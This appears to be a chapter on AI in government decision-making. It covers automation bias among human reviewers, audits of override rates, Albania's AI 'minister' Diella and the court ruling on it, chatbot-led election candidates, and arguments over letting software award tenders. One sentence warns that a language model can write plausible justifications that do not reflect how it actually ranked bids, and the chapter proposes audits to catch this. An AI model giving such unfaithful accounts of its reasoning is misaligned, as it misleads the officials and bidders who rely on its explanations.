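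A reviewer who sees only what the software selected cannot tell what it left out. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares such reviewers to the emperors of imperial China, who kept the right to decide while ministers and eunuchs controlled which documents reached them and drafted the replies. An official who signs an AI-written summary may be in a similar position. Niu recommends "auditable friction", meaning deliberate pauses and records that let people check how a file reached the decision-maker.

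Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state is more capable and more digital. He reads this as a sign that such states may hide failures inside their administration, but they may simply have fewer. The historical comparison therefore supports his advice better than the statistics do.

Spatola cites research finding that explanations of a system's output reduce excessive reliance on it only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the reviewer has a reason to check. The voter's telephone number would be more useful to the clerk in the electoral office than a paragraph on how the matching works.

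Reviewers can also write down their own decision before they see the software's. Suppose each case needs a yes or no, and the software and the reviewer each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of each other. In 1,000 cases, both are wrong in 10 and they disagree in 180. If a colleague then resolves 80% of the disagreements correctly, 36 errors remain, for a total of 46 instead of the 100 that either would make alone. The calculation fails if both tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same faulty record.

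In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Among the 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An office that wants to save money has a further reason not to make reviewers decide before they see the output, since a person must then decide every case. It could still do this for a random tenth of cases to measure how much reviewers change their minds once they see the output.

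**Audits of override rates.** The reviewer in the earlier example changed 75 decisions, an override rate of 7.5%. Another reviewer with the same rate might make 60 good changes and 15 bad ones, cutting errors from 100 to 55. Auditors cannot distinguish the two reviewers by this rate alone, so they have to decide a sample of cases again.

An office can also test reviewers by inserting cases that it knows to be wrong. A reviewer who catches 15 of 50 has a measured success rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Managers should therefore combine results from many reviewers before they judge a system, and should not punish an individual over one test. Repeating the test after several months would show whether vigilance has declined. The logs that the AI Act requires would help with such audits, but an office may delete them after six months unless another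 law or the system's purpose requires keeping them longer.

For Polish clerks, as for booth-level officers in West Bengal, agreeing with the software was the safe choice. Offices often make this worse by requiring a written reason only when someone disagrees. If a reason takes five minutes to write, a clerk with 72 seconds per case loses the time for about four other cases whenever they overrule the software. An office could instead require a short reason for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the clerk followed the software. It could also promise not to discipline anyone who overrules the software in good faith and records a reason.

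## Albania's AI minister and the argument over giving public office to software

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella ("sun") as the cabinet minister in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases from private firms. Diella never legally became a minister. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

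### What the president signed

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by a decree of 12 September 2025, which also made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A decree of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet and repeated the clause on the virtual minister. Parliament then approved the government in a confidence vote.

The clauses assigned a task to Rama and gave the software no powers. They set no general rules, so they left open how Diella would assess a bid and whether an official could overrule it. When Rama announced the plan, the government also gave no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

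### What Diella does

Rama said at first that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. The published usage figures instead cover Diella's work as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it has helped people find services and obtain official documents since January 2025.

*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video about a new system of centralised purchasing. In the video, the Diella avatar reports more than three million interactions and 160,000 electronically sealed documents, and describes procurement as a newly assigned and more ambitious task.

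At the Paris Peace Forum, Rama said that his government was "working on" a procurement process run entirely by AI, according to Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The news report *Rama* quotes him calling it a dream, and complicated. Albania's Constitutional Court describes Diella as a tool that processes data in tenders, which suggests some role in procurement, but in these statements neither the Court nor Rama identifies a contract that the software awarded.

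### Who built it, and the woman whose face it uses

Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. By September 2026, investigators were examining an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for diverting public money. The investigation alone does not prove the allegations or show that anyone tampered with Diella. But Diella still depends on people who could take bribes, even though the program itself does not.

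Diella's avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Tirana Times reports that she is suing the government, the agency and Rama, saying she agreed to the use of her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant but not for a minister. She wants €1 million in compensation. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Bisha's complaint resembles the German census case because she objects that the state collected personal data for one purpose and used it for another.

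### Why the constitutional challenge failed

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two clauses. They argued that the president had created a new ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. On 8 October 2026, more than a year after the decrees, the Court rejected the request by a majority.

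The Court's statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints, considers three grounds on which it might have heard the case:

- The Court can review general rules, but the clauses applied only to Rama.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies had not shown that the president had infringed a power of their own.
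- It can check whether an office-holder was eligible, but it found no office-holder to check.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. The judges held that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). They thus rejected the opposition's case partly on its own premise that software cannot be a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government could not excuse the title as a matter of image.

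The ruling leaves a gap in who can complain. If the president encroached on anyone's powers, they belonged to the prime minister, the cabinet or parliament. Rama is the prime minister, he leads the cabinet, and his party has a majority in parliament, so none of them had much reason to sue. By contrast, any voter in Germany could object to the voting computers.

The Court did set limits on AI in public administration. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists them as a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated. Responsibility always stays with the body or official that holds the legal power. On this reasoning, a ranking by Diella has no legal effect until the purchasing authority adopts it, and a losing bidder can challenge the authority's decision. A challenge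 helps the bidder only if it succeeds before the winner has done the work. Rama's plan for procurement run entirely by AI would also have to respect these limits.

Rama himself now describes Diella in similar terms. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He said every decision that affects the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account.

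### Candidates who promised to follow a chatbot

Victor Miller was one of two men who had already tried to bring software into office through elections. In 2024 he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified voter can be a candidate. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot under his own name because he was one. OpenAI, whose technology he used, cut off the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. Miller won about 3% of the primary vote.

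The same year, the businessman Steve Endacott ran for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". He planned to collect residents' ideas through a chatbot, have volunteers approve policies, and vote accordingly. He received 179 votes, about 0.3%. Unknown independents usually do badly, so neither result is much evidence of what voters think of software in office.

Both candidates would have held the office themselves, so voters who disliked the outcome would have known whom to vote out. No law would have stopped either man from ignoring his chatbot. A politician may promise to follow software, just as another may promise to follow a party. Miller's plan was still riskier than a party programme, because voters can read a programme in advance but could not have known what VIC would recommend.

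### The case for letting software award contracts

Rama argues that officials in a small country face pressures that software does not. Technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, he told The New York Times, according to Ta Nea. He called Albania "a country of cousins". Rama also wants Albania to join the European Union by 2030, which requires it to reduce corruption.

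Speed and consistency are further arguments for using software. If 20 firms each submit 300 pages, an official who spends a minute on each page needs 100 hours to read them all, and may judge the last bid more strictly than the first. Software could read everything the same day, and the office could rerun it to check that identical bids get identical scores.

Suppose software is also more accurate. Out of 1,000 tenders, officials choose the wrong firm in 150 and software in 50. If the law reserved the choice for officials, the best firm would lose in 100 more tenders, and taxpayers would pay for those mistakes.

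Scoring is only one stage of a tender. Before bids are scored, someone decides what to buy, who may bid and how much each criterion counts. Under one common formula, the lowest bid earns all the points for price, and higher bids earn proportionally fewer.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1 million | €1.2 million |
| Quality score out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Total if price counts 60% and quality 40% | 84 | 86 |
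| Total if price counts 70% and quality 30% | 88 | 85.3 |

An official who wants a particular bidder to win can choose scoring weights that favor it, or demand experience that only it has, and the software will then apply the rigged rule as written. Software could also look for suspicious tender conditions, such as those that repeatedly attract a single bidder. That would be useful decision support, and it would not require calling the software a minister.

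Centralising the decision can also reduce the average number of rigged contracts while making the worst year much worse. If 100 purchasing offices each award ten contracts a year, and ten corrupt offices rig all of theirs, 100 contracts are rigged each year. If one program replaces the offices, with a 5% chance each year of falling under the secret control of someone who rigs every contract, the average drops to 50 a year. But all 1,000 contracts are rigged in a year when the program is captured, and over ten years there is about a 40% chance of at least one such year. Auditors can compare a corrupt office with honest ones, but they could make a similar comparison for the captured program only if people also assessed some of the tenders.

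### A right to a human decision, or to a good one

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several justifications for such a right, including a person's interest in taking part and in receiving reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and software can sometimes give people a fairer hearing. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce.

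His argument applies well to a losing bidder. A firm that loses because an official favoured a cousin gains nothing from a human having made the decision. It would be better off with an accurate score and a usable explanation, for example that it lost by two points and would have won with a quality score above 65.

Calibration is hard to check in procurement. A program that predicts how likely each bidder is to finish the work on time is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 firms it rates at 80% do so. In 100 tenders with five bidders each, it makes 500 predictions, but the state sees only how the 100 winners perform. If the program wrongly rates new firms as unreliable, they never win, and the state gets no evidence of the mistake. Officials also see only how the winners perform, but they differ in which firms they are willing to risk hiring. An office could get some of the missing evidence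 by awarding small contracts at random among bidders with similar scores, if the law allows it.

Huq's right would therefore require regular testing, and someone would have to choose the tests and act on the results. He can accept that, since he objects to involving a human in every decision, not to having humans supervise the system.

### Whether people can follow the decision

The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithms "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that it can undermine legitimacy even when it produces good results. He builds on David Estlund's objection to government by experts, that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to rule people who can reasonably dispute their expertise. Danaher holds that people must be able to understand and take part in public decisions, and that complex software may prevent both. He considers resisting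 such systems, which would sacrifice their benefits, and adapting to them through human review or better tools for understanding, which he doubts would be enough.

Procurement only partly supports this view. Citizens already have little part in choosing government suppliers, and a corrupt official's real reasons are as hidden as a neural network's. A program that published its scores and reasons could make awards easier to follow, as long as the reasons were the real ones. A language model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect how it ranked the bids, so auditors would have to change parts of a bid and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

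Danaher's worry applies more strongly earlier in the process, when people argue over whether to build a road or a clinic, and whether local jobs should count in a tender. If software settled these questions because it predicted the benefits more accurately, citizens might still be able to read its reasons, but their disagreement would no longer affect the result. In the example above, firm A can learn from an explanation why it lost under the 60% rule, but not why price should count for 60%. People can reasonably disagree about that weight, and a more accurate program would not resolve the disagreement.

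### Someone to blame and remove

A minister who awards a contract to a friend risks losing office and going to prison. Rama praises the software for not fearing reprisals, but this also means that the threat of punishment can deter only the people who build, buy and supervise it. Switching off a faulty program prevents its next bad award, and may be easier than dismissing a well-connected official, but the prospect of being switched off does not improve the program's earlier decisions.

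Ministers already answer for thousands of purchases they never see, because they can set the rules, demand the files and replace the people in charge, so a person need not choose every supplier. Someone who answers for software needs similar control, including access to its records, the power to change it and enough expert staff to test it. Albania named its prime minister as responsible, so voters know whom to punish, but he might not know about a rigged score, and voters normally get that chance only every four years.

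Engin and colleagues propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must stay answerable. This is easiest to apply to choices such as abandoning a tender after a disaster, banning a firm from future contracts or waiving a rule. It is less clear whether the core should include routine awards, which spend public money but may require only arithmetic. If it included all of them, the state would give up real gains in accuracy. It seems more sensible to let software calculate routine scores under rules for which a named person answers, and to leave exceptional decisions to officials.

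### If the software were accurate and explainable

Accuracy would remove the objections about wrong awards and unfair treatment of particular firms, and reliable explanations would answer most of Danaher's worry about individual contracts, but neither would give the system permission to decide. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that software exercises public power when it allocates benefits or determines legal status, and that the people must delegate this power through representative institutions that can also refuse. Albania's decrees fall short of this standard, since the Constitutional Court found that they are not a sufficient legal basis for new powers. A statute passed after open debate could answer this objection, and Mei and Broyde's view implies that a town should be able to decline to use the system for its own purchases.

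Albania would also still depend on its suppliers. A test covers only the version tested, and a foreign company may replace or withdraw a model that a ministry relies on. Engin and colleagues warn that a state which governs through privately controlled computing and data lacks the practical ability and legitimacy it needs. Albania could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of a fixed model, but it would then miss later improvements.

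One objection is that software is harder to replace than a minister, and this could become more true the longer the software works well. A prime minister can dismiss a minister and appoint another the same day, but an office that switches off its software needs people who can read 6,000 pages of bids and defend a ranking in court. After ten years of good results, it may no longer employ any. It could keep some of them and have them assess a share of tenders without the software, but their salaries would use up part of the savings that made automation attractive.
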